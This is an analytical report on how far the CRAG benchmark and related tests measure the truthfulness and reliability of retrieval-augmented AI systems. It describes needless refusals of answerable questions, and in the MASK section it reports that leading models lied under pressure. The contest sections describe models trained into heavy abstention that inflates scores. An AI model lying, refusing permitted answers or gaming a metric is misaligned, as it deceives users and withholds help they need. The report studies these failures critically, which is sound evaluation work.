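Suppose a model is asked when Chuck Berry released his first studio album. The right answer is 1957, but the only retrieved page gives 1959. Suppose also that the model is right 80% of the time when it copies a date from a retrieved page, 90% of the time when it recalls a date clearly, and 25% of the time when it picks one of four plausible years.

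| Response | CRAG grade | True | Supported by the page | Honest | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1959", copied from the page and taken to be right | −1 | no | yes | yes | 80% |
| "1957", recalled clearly, against the page | +1 | yes | no | yes | 90% |
| "1957", a lucky pick from four years, stated as fact | +1 | yes | no | no | 25% |
| "1958", recalled clearly but wrongly | −1 | no | no | yes | 90% |
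| "I don't know", although the model represents 1957 as right | 0 | makes no claim about the album | makes no claim to support | no | none stated |

The grade depends only on the "True" column. The two dishonest responses score 1 and 0, while the three honest ones score −1, 1 and −1. The lucky guess counts as dishonest because the model states 1957 as a fact without saying it is a guess. It would not count as dishonest under a narrower definition, in which a response is dishonest only if it contradicts what the model believes.

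After R-Tuning on CRAG, the model that Wei and colleagues tested answered "I don't know" to most of the school mathematics problems it had previously solved. It is hard to tell whether this was dishonest, because the training may have damaged the model's ability to solve the problems as well as its willingness to answer. In APEX's contest entry, a separate program replaced some answers with "I don't know", so those replies were no evidence of what the language model represented as true.

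### From "graded correct" to "truthful"

To get from a grade to a claim about the model's truthfulness in the everyday sense, one needs four steps:

1. The grader accepted the answer, so it agrees with the reference answer.
2. It agrees with the reference answer, so it is true.
3. It is true, so the model represented it as true.
4. The model said what it represented as true on this question, so it generally does so.

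The first two steps are mostly safe. The judge models that Yang and colleagues validated rarely accepted answers that people had rejected, and wrong reference answers, like the one about Anthony Davis's missed games, seem to be rare.

The third is weaker, because a blind guess on a comparison question is right half the time. A correct answer about an obscure date or share price is much better evidence that the model had the fact, from memory or a page.

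CRAG provides almost no support for the fourth step, because its questions give a model no reason to say anything false. A model that correctly names the director of a film might still misreport its own mistakes, or defend a false claim when a user tells it to.

The best defence of the score is that people who ask a factual question want the right answer. A wrong release date for an album doesn't help someone looking it up, even if the model copied it faithfully from a page or gave it sincerely. Yang and colleagues define truthfulness as the average grade and do not claim to know what a model believes. Because CRAG grades only the answers, a system also cannot earn points by sounding candid or citing many pages.

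This is a good defence for a user who needs only the answer, but not for an accountant who has to cite the document behind a figure, or for a company whose internal rules differ from what the model learned in training. Yang and colleagues describe RAG as a way to give "grounded answers", but neither of their grading procedures checks whether the supplied pages support the response.

The CRAG paper concludes from the commercial assistants' hallucination rates that their answers are "still not trustworthy". That inference is sound, because frequent errors are enough to make a system untrustworthy. A high score would not show that a system is trustworthy, because the score doesn't measure whether sources support the answers or whether the system is honest.

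### Tests of support by sources

The LiveRAG challenge of 2025 scored correctness and faithfulness separately. In it, 25 teams each answered 500 new questions within two hours (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025, *SIGIR 2025*). All used the same language model, Falcon3-10B-Instruct, and the same collection of 15 million web documents. Each team submitted its answers with the passages it had put in the prompt.

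To measure faithfulness, a judge model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) split each answer into claims and compared every claim with the passages. A claim scores 1 if at least one passage implies it, −1 if the passages contradict it and 0 otherwise. The faithfulness score is the average of these claim scores. Correctness is scored from −1 to 2 and combines how much of the reference answer the response covers with how much of the response is relevant. The table shows some of the results. The two sessions had mostly different questions.

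| Team | Session | Correctness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMIT-ADMS | 1 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| Ped100X | 1 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| BagBag | 1 | 0.69 | −0.91 |
| UniClustRAG | 1 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Magikarp | 2 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| AugmentRAG-TUD | 2 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Magikarp ranked first on correctness in its session and AugmentRAG-TUD ranked last, but their faithfulness scores are nearly equal. BagBag and UniClustRAG have equal correctness scores but very different faithfulness scores. Across the 13 teams in the second session, the two measures still have a correlation of about 0.55.

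BagBag's faithfulness score of −0.91 should be read with some caution, because the judge probably gave −1 to many claims that merely lacked support. Under the published formula, a claim gets −1 only if every passage contradicts it, while an unsupported claim gets 0. BagBag had shortened its passages drastically, and Carmel and colleagues report that such truncation badly hurt one team's faithfulness score. But cutting text should leave claims unsupported rather than contradicted. Human reviewers checked the leading teams' answers for coverage, relevance and quality, but not for faithfulness, so they would not have caught such errors.

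FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, isolates faithfulness more strictly. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request and an instruction to use only the document. A response passes if every claim in it follows from the prompt or needs no support. The model must follow the document even where outside knowledge conflicts with it, so in the Chuck Berry example "1959" would pass and "1957" would fail, while CRAG grades them the other way round. Judge models first disqualify responses that do not properly address the request, because a vague answer could otherwise pass by claiming very little.

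Faithfulness proved hard to grade automatically. Jacovi and colleagues tested three judge models against human labels, using the best of seven prompts for each. GPT-4o passed 32% of the responses that people labelled unsupported, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 45% and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56%. CRAG's judges only had to compare a short answer with a reference, and they wrongly passed answers far less often.

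The successor, which Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) present in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, has improved judges and adds tests of answering from memory, answering with a search tool and answering questions about images. These are some of the percentages from December 2025, without the image test:

| Model | Document only | Memory only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
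| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |

A model's score on the search test, the one most like CRAG, only weakly predicts its faithfulness to a document. Across all 15 models that Cheng and colleagues list, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.18. o3 does better than Claude 4.5 Opus with search but far worse with a document. Gemini 3 Pro scores 20 points higher than its predecessor with search but 5 points lower with documents, and the margins of error of about 2 points on each score are too small to explain that drop. The tests also differ in the length and style of the answers, so the format may account for part of the difference in results.

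### A test of honesty

Unlike these tests, the MASK benchmark (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) examines what a model represents as true. It asks about the same fact in two ways. One prompt pressures the model to say something false, for example by casting it as a publicist for a company with something to hide. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally, and the researchers treat a consistent answer to these as the model's belief.

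They then measure accuracy by comparing the model's belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing its statement under pressure with its belief. A model that believes something false and repeats it under pressure is therefore inaccurate but honest, while one that gives the right answer when asked neutrally but denies it when playing a publicist is accurate but dishonest.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that leading models often lied under pressure even though they did well on earlier tests of truthfulness. CRAG corresponds most closely to MASK's neutral questions, so a model's CRAG score could rise without any change in its honesty as MASK measures it. MASK is also limited because it infers a model's beliefs from what the model says when it is under no pressure to lie, and a model could be consistently misleading then too.

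### What models do without enough evidence

Several experiments have examined what models do when the retrieved text lacks the answer, as the stored pages do for many CRAG questions.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if a reader could get a plausible answer from it, even a wrong one. A page that gives the wrong year is therefore sufficient. Unlike the method used to estimate CRAG's recall, this definition needs no reference answer, so a system could apply it to a new question. Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised sufficient text with 93% accuracy on 115 human-labelled examples.

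The same 115 examples show how one score can combine two weaknesses. The table applies CRAG's formula to the published percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient text (%) | Wrong, insufficient text (%) | Score, sufficient text | Score, insufficient text | Score, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 15.4 | 69.8 | 7.7 | 41.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 36.5 | 82.5 | −26.9 | 33.0 |
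| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 40.4 | 69.8 | −30.8 | 24.3 |

GPT-4o had the best overall score, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more reliable when the text contained an answer. A developer with a very good search engine might reasonably prefer Claude, but 63 examples with sufficient text and 52 without are too few to be sure.

Adding passages also made models abstain less often. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and some of the extra answers were wrong. GPT-4 Turbo similarly abstained less and gave more wrong answers when it was given passages on CRAG.

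Models can answer correctly even when the text is insufficient, so a system should not necessarily refuse such questions. Joren and colleagues report that leading models were right on 35% to 62% of them on larger datasets. Some answers came from memory, some were lucky choices between two options, and in other cases the text supplied one missing link in a chain of facts. Combining the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence raised the share of right answers by up to 10 percentage points over using confidence alone, at the same rate of answering.

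Irrelevant pages can also cause the opposite mistake. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, gave Qwen2.5 7B ten irrelevant passages per question. It refused 35.5% of the questions it should have been able to answer from memory. It refused none of them when it had no passages, or when it had one helpful passage and nine irrelevant ones.

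They then fine-tuned the model in several ways and repeated the test with ten irrelevant passages. The truthfulness scores below apply CRAG's formula to the published refusal rates and accuracies. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Training | Score by CRAG's formula | Answerable questions refused (%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42 | 35.5 | 0.325 |
| R-Tuning | −12 | 67.8 | 0.408 |
| Irrelevant passages in the prompt, "I don't know" for unknown facts | 9 | 27.0 | 0.216 |
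| Mixed passages in the prompt, always the right answer | −14 | 0.0 | 0.189 |

R-Tuning raises the CRAG score by 30 points but worsens calibration and nearly doubles needless refusals. The version with the best Brier score never refuses, and its CRAG score is slightly lower than R-Tuning's. Zhou and colleagues conclude that better refusal does not imply better calibration, and these figures show the same is true of a better CRAG score.

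### Rewarding the decision about evidence

CRAG gives a full point to a correct answer from memory, even if the retrieved pages do not contain it. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a model to state whether the evidence is sufficient before it answers. If it is, the model must quote the supporting sentences, and if not, it may offer an answer from memory with a warning. The user then gets a possible answer and learns that no retrieved page supports it, which CRAG's three grades cannot record.

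The model earns its training reward in stages, with 0.5 points for correct formatting and another point for correctly deciding whether the evidence is sufficient. It can earn more, for the sentences it quotes and for its answer, only if it correctly decides that the evidence is sufficient. Zhao and colleagues don't score answers from memory because they don't want to encourage them.

Their test is equally strict. It marks a response without a warning as wrong when the necessary passages are missing, even if the answer is right. The table shows results for four versions of the small model Qwen3 4B on 500 HotpotQA questions. The evidence was retrieved for 296 of them and not for the other 204.

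| Version | Right when evidence is present (%) | Signals that evidence is missing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 89.5 | 60.8 |
| ARENA | 90.5 | 38.7 |
| TrustAlign | 11.5 | 96.6 |
| GRACE | 91.6 | 66.2 |

ARENA and TrustAlign are earlier training methods. ARENA's reward does not account for missing evidence, and the model learned to answer even without it. TrustAlign made the model refuse almost everything. GRACE improves on the prompt by only a few points here. The gain is larger on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, where the rate of recognising missing evidence rises from 42.2% to 74.9%, though performance on questions with evidence falls by 4.6 points.

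Zhao and colleagues call this behaviour "honesty", but in this report's terms it is accurate reporting about the evidence. A model can fail at it without being dishonest, by wrongly treating a passage that is only related to the question as enough to answer it.

That mistake remains common. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open-weight models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. On 300 questions with insufficient evidence, the models still answered between 40.0% (Phi-4) and 99.3% (SmolLM2-135M). Size helped only up to a point, and Qwen3 32B answered 48.7% while the smaller Qwen3 14B answered 40.7%. The more cautious models also tended to refuse questions that did have sufficient evidence. Qwen3 14B refused 27.0% of them. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading closed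 models.

Chen and colleagues argue that training such as TruthRL cannot fix this, because a model rewarded for its answers learns the limits of its own knowledge, not whether the passages contain the fact. They are right that such a reward is the same for a remembered answer and a supported one. But TruthRL's training prompts included retrieved pages, so what the model learned to answer could depend on them. The criticism also fits GRACE poorly, which they group with TruthRL, because GRACE directly rewards the decision about evidence.

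An alternative, RINSE, judges whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question before any model writes an answer. It combines three checks: whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage contains a likely answer, and whether a small language model's internal state indicates that the passages are sufficient when it reads them together. Given one sufficient and one insufficient example from the same source, RINSE ranks the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for GPT-6 Luna and 50% for chance.

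In practice the benefit was modest. Placed in front of the 12 models, RINSE cut the average rate of answering without enough evidence from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also reduced the rate of answering with enough evidence from 86.1% to 78.3%. (The paper uses questions from the CRAG benchmark to train RINSE, while "CRAG" in its results table means Corrective RAG.)

### Where a wrong answer comes from

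A RAG system can fail in its search, in reading what it found, in what it recalls from memory, or in its decision to answer at all. CRAG's final score adds up the results of all four. GPT-4 Turbo's result in Task 1 (35.9% correct, 28.2% incorrect, 35.9% missing) shows how much this leaves open. If the supplied pages contained the answer to 69% of the questions, the estimate for the top five pages, both of these breakdowns fit:

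| | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every error is a reading error** | | | |
| Pages contain the answer | 35.9 | 28.2 | 4.9 |
| Pages lack the answer | 0 | 0 | 31.0 |
| **Every error is a failure to abstain** | | | |
| Pages contain the answer | 35.9 | 0 | 33.1 |
| Pages lack the answer | 0 | 28.2 | 2.8 |

The truthfulness score is 7.7 in both cases. In the first, the developer should improve how the model reads the retrieved text. In the second, the model needs to get better at detecting when evidence is missing, and it also declines to answer far too often when the evidence is there. The actual case is presumably somewhere between the two, and some correct answers must have come from the model's memory.

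CRAG's three tasks use the same questions, so comparing them helps somewhat to show where a system's score comes from. A run without retrieval tests the model's memory and whether it answers or abstains. If a system's score rises sharply from Task 1 to Task 2, its database queries are probably useful. If the score falls from Task 2 to Task 3, the system is probably selecting poorly from the 50 pages or being misled by irrelevant text in them.

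These comparisons show only roughly where a problem lies, because each step changes both the evidence and the amount of text the model has to read. They also cannot show whether the search query was bad, because all three tasks start from the same stored search.

Labelling each question by whether the supplied material was sufficient to answer it would separate search failures from other errors. Yang and colleagues collected similar judgments to estimate recall, but they do not break down their scores by whether the pages contained the answer. Testing whether a model read an answer or remembered it requires different questions, such as those in NeoQA, one of the datasets that Chen and colleagues used. NeoQA asks about invented news events, which no model can have memorised. On this dataset, four methods that judged the evidence through a model's generated answer put 50.3% to 52.0% of pairs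 in the right order, barely better than chance, while RINSE reached 77.3%.

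## How far the scores predict reliability in use

A CRAG score describes how a system handled a fixed set of questions from early 2024. Anyone who uses it to choose an assistant assumes that their users ask similar questions and that the stored answers are still a fair standard.

### What the sample leaves out

All of CRAG's questions are in English. Yang and colleagues planned to add conversations and other languages, but their 2025 successor dataset added conversations but no other languages. A system may do worse in a language with fewer web pages, because its search finds less and its model was trained on less text in that language. Other organisations do test RAG systems in several languages, including the US standards institute NIST, which ran a multilingual evaluation in 2025. *RAG TREC Instrument for Multilingual Evaluation (RAGTIME) 2025* lists separate judgements for documents,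 facts in the answers and citations.

CRAG also tests only short answers. The baseline prompt told models to answer "in as few words as possible", so most responses contain a single fact. An assistant that writes a full page may make 20 claims. If each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the page is free of errors only 36% of the time.

CRAG has no separate category for medicine or law, so any questions about them would have to be among the 788 in the open domain. The datasheet in the *Supplemental Materials* recommends CRAG for "any RAG or QA evaluation task" and lists no tasks to avoid, which is too broad. For example, the right dose of a drug can depend on the patient's age and other medicines, so the best response may be to ask about them. CRAG's human graders would count that response as a missing answer.

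The truthfulness score subtracts one point for every incorrect answer, however much harm the answer does. Suppose that 90% of the questions to a broker's assistant are about company history and 10% are about prices. The assistant gets 10% of the history questions and 20% of the price questions wrong, and a mistake costs the user $1 on history and $50 on prices. Replacing half of the history mistakes with "I don't know" raises the score by 4.5 percentage points and saves users an average of 4.5 cents per question. Doing the same for prices saves them 50 cents per question but raises the score by only 1 percentage point, so a developer guided by the score would fix the history mistakes first.

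### One share price, two years later

The question about the "current" price of Teleflex shares, which saidinesh_pola raised on the contest forum, has a stored answer from early 2024, 249.07 USD. Three systems that face this question in December 2026 could fare as follows:

- An assistant that searches the live web gives today's price. This is what a user would want, but a judge model that compares it with the stored answer marks it incorrect.
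- A system that gets the query time and the stored data looks up the 2024 price and earns a point, as it would have in 2024.
- A model that saw the question and answer in training repeats "249.07 USD" without looking anything up. It also earns a point.

As CRAG's reference answers go out of date, a good assistant can score badly, and a model that answers well from memory can score like a good RAG system. The people who graded the commercial assistants in 2024 took the date of each answer into account, but the automatic grading script does not.

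Questions with real-time or fast-changing answers make up 23% of the total, and the first problem affects most of them. It also affects some slow-changing questions, such as the paper's example "Who won the Grammy award last year?", and some false-premise questions, such as the one about Cádiz's game "yesterday". The static questions should keep their answers.

### Public answers and the private set

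Models can memorise answers of every kind, including old share prices. The organisers released 2,706 questions (61% of the total) with their answers, and anyone can download a copy of the CRAG data from the Quivr account on Hugging Face. Companies that collect training text from the web therefore had access to the answers, though this does not show that any particular model learned them.

Static questions are poor evidence of whether a model has seen CRAG, because a model can learn Adele's career from thousands of ordinary pages. CRAG's wrong reference answers, such as the one about Anthony Davis's missed games, would be better evidence, because a model that gave several of them without retrieval would probably have seen the dataset. Researchers could also compare a model's scores on the public questions with its scores on new questions built from the same templates.

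The private set protects against memorised question-and-answer pairs as long as Meta keeps it secret, but its questions come from the same months as the public ones, so they age too. Because the makers divided the questions at random, the private set also shares templates and conventions with the public sets, so a system can learn from the public questions when to reply "invalid question". Most researchers cannot use the private set.

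The 2024 data updates corrected questions and answers but did not move the whole set to a later date. The hosting plan says users can access previous versions of the data, but the datasheet says older versions will not be kept. Researchers should therefore save the version they use and name it when they report their scores.

### CRAG's scoring applied to images and conversations

A team that included some of CRAG's makers built a new benchmark for smart glasses instead of refreshing CRAG. *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,462 single questions and 1,956 conversations about 7,943 images, most of them taken with such glasses. A user might look at a car and ask when it went out of production. The system has to recognise the car before it can look up the date. It can search 800,000 web pages and 68,000 images with data about the objects in them.

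Finding the object is often the harder step. The image collection covers 93% of the objects in the questions, but searching with the whole photo finds the right one only 52% of the time. Cropping the photo by hand raises this to 58%.

Scoring follows CRAG's automatic grading, with no half credit, although the people who graded the contest entries still gave half a point for acceptable answers. Conversations average 4.9 turns. To imitate a user who gives up, a session ends after two successive wrong or missing answers, and all remaining turns count as missing.

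This rule changes when guessing raises a system's expected score. Suppose a system has just failed a turn and expects to earn G more points if the conversation continues past the current turn. Saying "I don't know" earns nothing and forfeits G. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected value of p(1 + G) − (1 − p), which is positive if p is above 1/(2 + G). With G = 1, the break-even confidence is 33%, compared with 50% in CRAG.

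In *A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, the contestants Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2025) describe a different rule, under which a conversation ends only after two wrong answers in a row. Saying "I don't know" after a wrong answer then preserves G, and the break-even confidence rises to (1 + G)/(2 + G), or 67% in the same example. A small change in the stopping rule can therefore encourage a system to abstain rather than guess.

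The table shows results on single questions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 searched the live web in September 2025, while the other systems used only the benchmark's material.

| System | Search | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Missing (%) | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | none | 37.4 | 19.0 | 43.7 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | images | 39.3 | 16.8 | 43.9 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | images and web | 48.7 | 17.2 | 34.1 | 31.5 |
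| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | none | 30.9 | 40.2 | 28.9 | −9.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | images and web | 30.7 | 68.4 | 0.9 | −37.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | images and web | 35.3 | 43.9 | 20.8 | −8.6 |
| Contest winner | images and web | 29.3 | 9.6 | 61.2 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5 | live web | 62.7 | 30.5 | 6.8 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | live web | 58.2 | 38.7 | 3.1 | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | live web | 45.7 | 48.5 | 5.8 | −2.8 |

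GPT-5 and the much simpler GPT-5 Mini set-up score almost the same, although GPT-5 gives 14 more correct answers and 13 more incorrect ones per 100 questions. There is a similar tie between ChatGPT Plus and Meta SG on CRAG.

Adding web search to image search raised both accuracy and the hallucination rate for all nine models that Wang and colleagues tested in the simple set-up. CRAG's baselines showed the same trade-off, but here the truthfulness score rose for eight of the nine models, whereas adding web pages on CRAG had lowered it for seven of eight. One likely reason is that the newer set-up rewrites the question to name the object before searching, while CRAG's stored pages all come from searches using the original wording. The one model whose score did not rise, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost stopped abstaining when it had both kinds of search, and most of its answers were wrong.

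In conversations, GPT-5 answered 70.0% of turns correctly and 26.1% incorrectly, for a score of 45.0. Wang and colleagues say these questions are easier than the standalone ones, yet 27% of GPT-5's conversations ended early. Caution can also end conversations early. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error rate of only 13.4%, but 88% of its conversations ended early.

### A strict judge

The hallucination rates on CRAG-MM are probably too high. Wang and colleagues report that the labels from their judge model, GPT-4o, match human labels 99.1% of the time. But the published precision and recall figures imply that about 86% of the answers in this check were missing, and missing answers are easy to recognise. Of the answers that GPT-4o marked incorrect, people marked only 68.1% incorrect. GPT-4o also rejected 9.2% of the answers that people accepted.

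If the judge made the same kinds of error at the same rates on GPT-5's answers, people would have marked about 67% correct and 27% incorrect, for a score of 40 instead of 32. This estimate is rough because the judge's mistakes may differ between systems. Outdated reference answers may also lower the score. One of the paper's example questions is about the price of a sofa on Amazon, and a system that searched in September 2025 could have found a newer price than the one in the reference answer.

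### What contestants did in 2025

The 2025 KDD Cup was based on the benchmark. According to AIcrowd's *Meta CRAG Challenge 2025 Winners Announcement* (2025), more than 900 participants submitted over 5,000 entries, and db3, which won the 2024 contest, took the grand prize for questions about first-person images.

Contestants again scored well by answering little. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Solution for Meta KDD Cup' 25*, list the top six teams on the automatic leaderboard for Task 1, in which systems could search only the image collection. Four of them were:

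| Team | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Missing (%) | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dianping-Trust-Safety | 18.1 | 10.8 | 71.1 | 7.3 |
| db3 | 12.6 | 7.3 | 80.1 | 5.3 |
| BlackPearl | 7.3 | 3.0 | 89.7 | 4.3 |
| USTGZ-KIMI | 4.4 | 1.5 | 94.0 | 2.9 |

USTGZ-KIMI came fifth while answering only 6% of the questions. About three-quarters of its answers were right, compared with 63% of the leader's, but it would be of little use to someone wearing smart glasses because it so rarely gave an answer.

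Zhang, Qi and their colleagues, who competed as Dianping-Trust-Safety, trained Llama 3.2 11B with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 after a first round of fine-tuning. The model learned to leave 90.9% of questions unanswered and got only 5.9% right, yet its score rose from −23.8 to 2.7. They call this a "reward black hole". To fix it, they trained the model first on easy questions, then on an equal mix of easy and hard ones, and finally on the contest's own mix. Accuracy recovered to 19.0% and the score reached 9.3. With web search, accuracy was 28.2% and the score was 15.1.

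BlackPearl's gains on conversations also came mostly from adjusting how often the model refused. Training on examples labelled "I don't know" raised its score from 7.0 to 13.2. Better search and ranking added less than 2 points, and reducing the share of refusals in the training data then added 2.5.

The third-placed team in Task 1 compared an answer based on retrieved text with one generated without it, and withheld the answer if the two disagreed or a separate check gave low confidence. *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (Chen, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary retrieval on its own raised accuracy from 25.0% to 27.9% but also raised errors from 59.6% to 62.5%, so the score stayed at −34.6. The full system scored 11.5 and withheld answers to 82.7% of questions. These percentages fit a local test of 104 questions,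 on which the system would have given 15 right answers and three wrong ones, too few answers to estimate its error rate well.

The most direct warning about using CRAG scores for prediction comes from the db3 team, whose gains did not carry over even to new questions from the same benchmark. In *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained many versions of their model and searched for the best combination in each subject area. They also considered refusing to answer questions in any subject area where no version scored above zero. The chosen combinations did much better on the team's own validation questions but did not repeat those gains on the contest server. Xia and colleagues found that the less they selected, the less their results were inflated.

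Human grading changed the results again. On conversations, it raised db3's score from 17.2 to 36.8 but BlackPearl's only from 17.5 to 30.9, so BlackPearl lost first place. According to BlackPearl's paper, the system gained less because fewer of its answers had been marked wrong, which left human graders fewer to correct.

### How much carries over

In both CRAG and CRAG-MM, more search tends to produce more correct and more incorrect answers, obscure entities are harder, and the scoring leads developers to build systems that abstain. However, scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. GPT-5 scored 42.3 in a test on CRAG and 32.2 on CRAG-MM, but the gap may not be due to images, because the questions, search material, prompts and judge models also differed. Even within *CRAG-MM*, the winning team's results are not directly comparable with GPT-5's, because the former come from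 the private test set and the latter from the public one.

Wang and colleagues included a direct test of transfer. They used two subject areas only in the private test set, so contestants could not tune their systems to them. But the paper does not name the two areas or report separate scores for them. Those scores would be especially interesting for systems like db3's, which sends plant questions and mathematics questions through different programs.

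CRAG-MM can also age in the same ways as CRAG. AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* allow anyone to download CRAG-MM's validation and public test sets, even after the contest.

### Audits by news organisations

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) covers questions closer to everyday use. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 responses, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found major accuracy problems in 20% of the responses, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and at least one significant problem of any kind in 45%.

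The broadcasters' 20% falls within the range of 16% to 25% incorrect answers that Yang and colleagues found for commercial assistants in 2024. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the broadcasters asked only about news and graded longer answers, where a single bad claim was enough for the answer to count toward the 20%. CRAG has no figure comparable to the 31% for sourcing, because it does not grade sources.

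*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), a study by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, found a much higher error rate. The researchers gave eight search assistants excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Over 60% of the 1,600 responses were wrong. The task is narrow and unusually hard for assistants that cannot open a publisher's pages, so this figure is not a general error rate either. But it shows how much the error rate can change when the task changes from finding a fact to identifying its source.

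### Measuring a system on its own questions

A company that wants to know how reliable an assistant will be has to test it on its own users' questions, in their languages and with the documents the assistant will search. It should keep some of those questions out of tuning, because repeated selection can quickly inflate a score, as it did for db3.

People who know the subject should judge each answer by what was true on the day the assistant gave it, and check whether the cited documents support it. For long answers, they need to count wrong claims as well as wrong responses. For conversations, they should leave the assistant's earlier mistakes in place, since a real user's next question will follow from them.

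The company then needs the rates of correct, incorrect and missing answers for each kind of question, and an estimate of the loss from each incorrect or missing answer. Multiplying each rate by its loss and by how often users ask that kind of question, then adding the results, gives an expected loss. This can rank systems differently from their truthfulness scores.

Detecting rare but serious mistakes takes a larger sample. If an assistant answers 300 randomly chosen questions about drug doses without an error, its true error rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate would answer all 300 correctly about 5% of the time. To rule out an error rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, the company would need about 3,000 questions answered without an error. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the model, the search engine or the documents changed.
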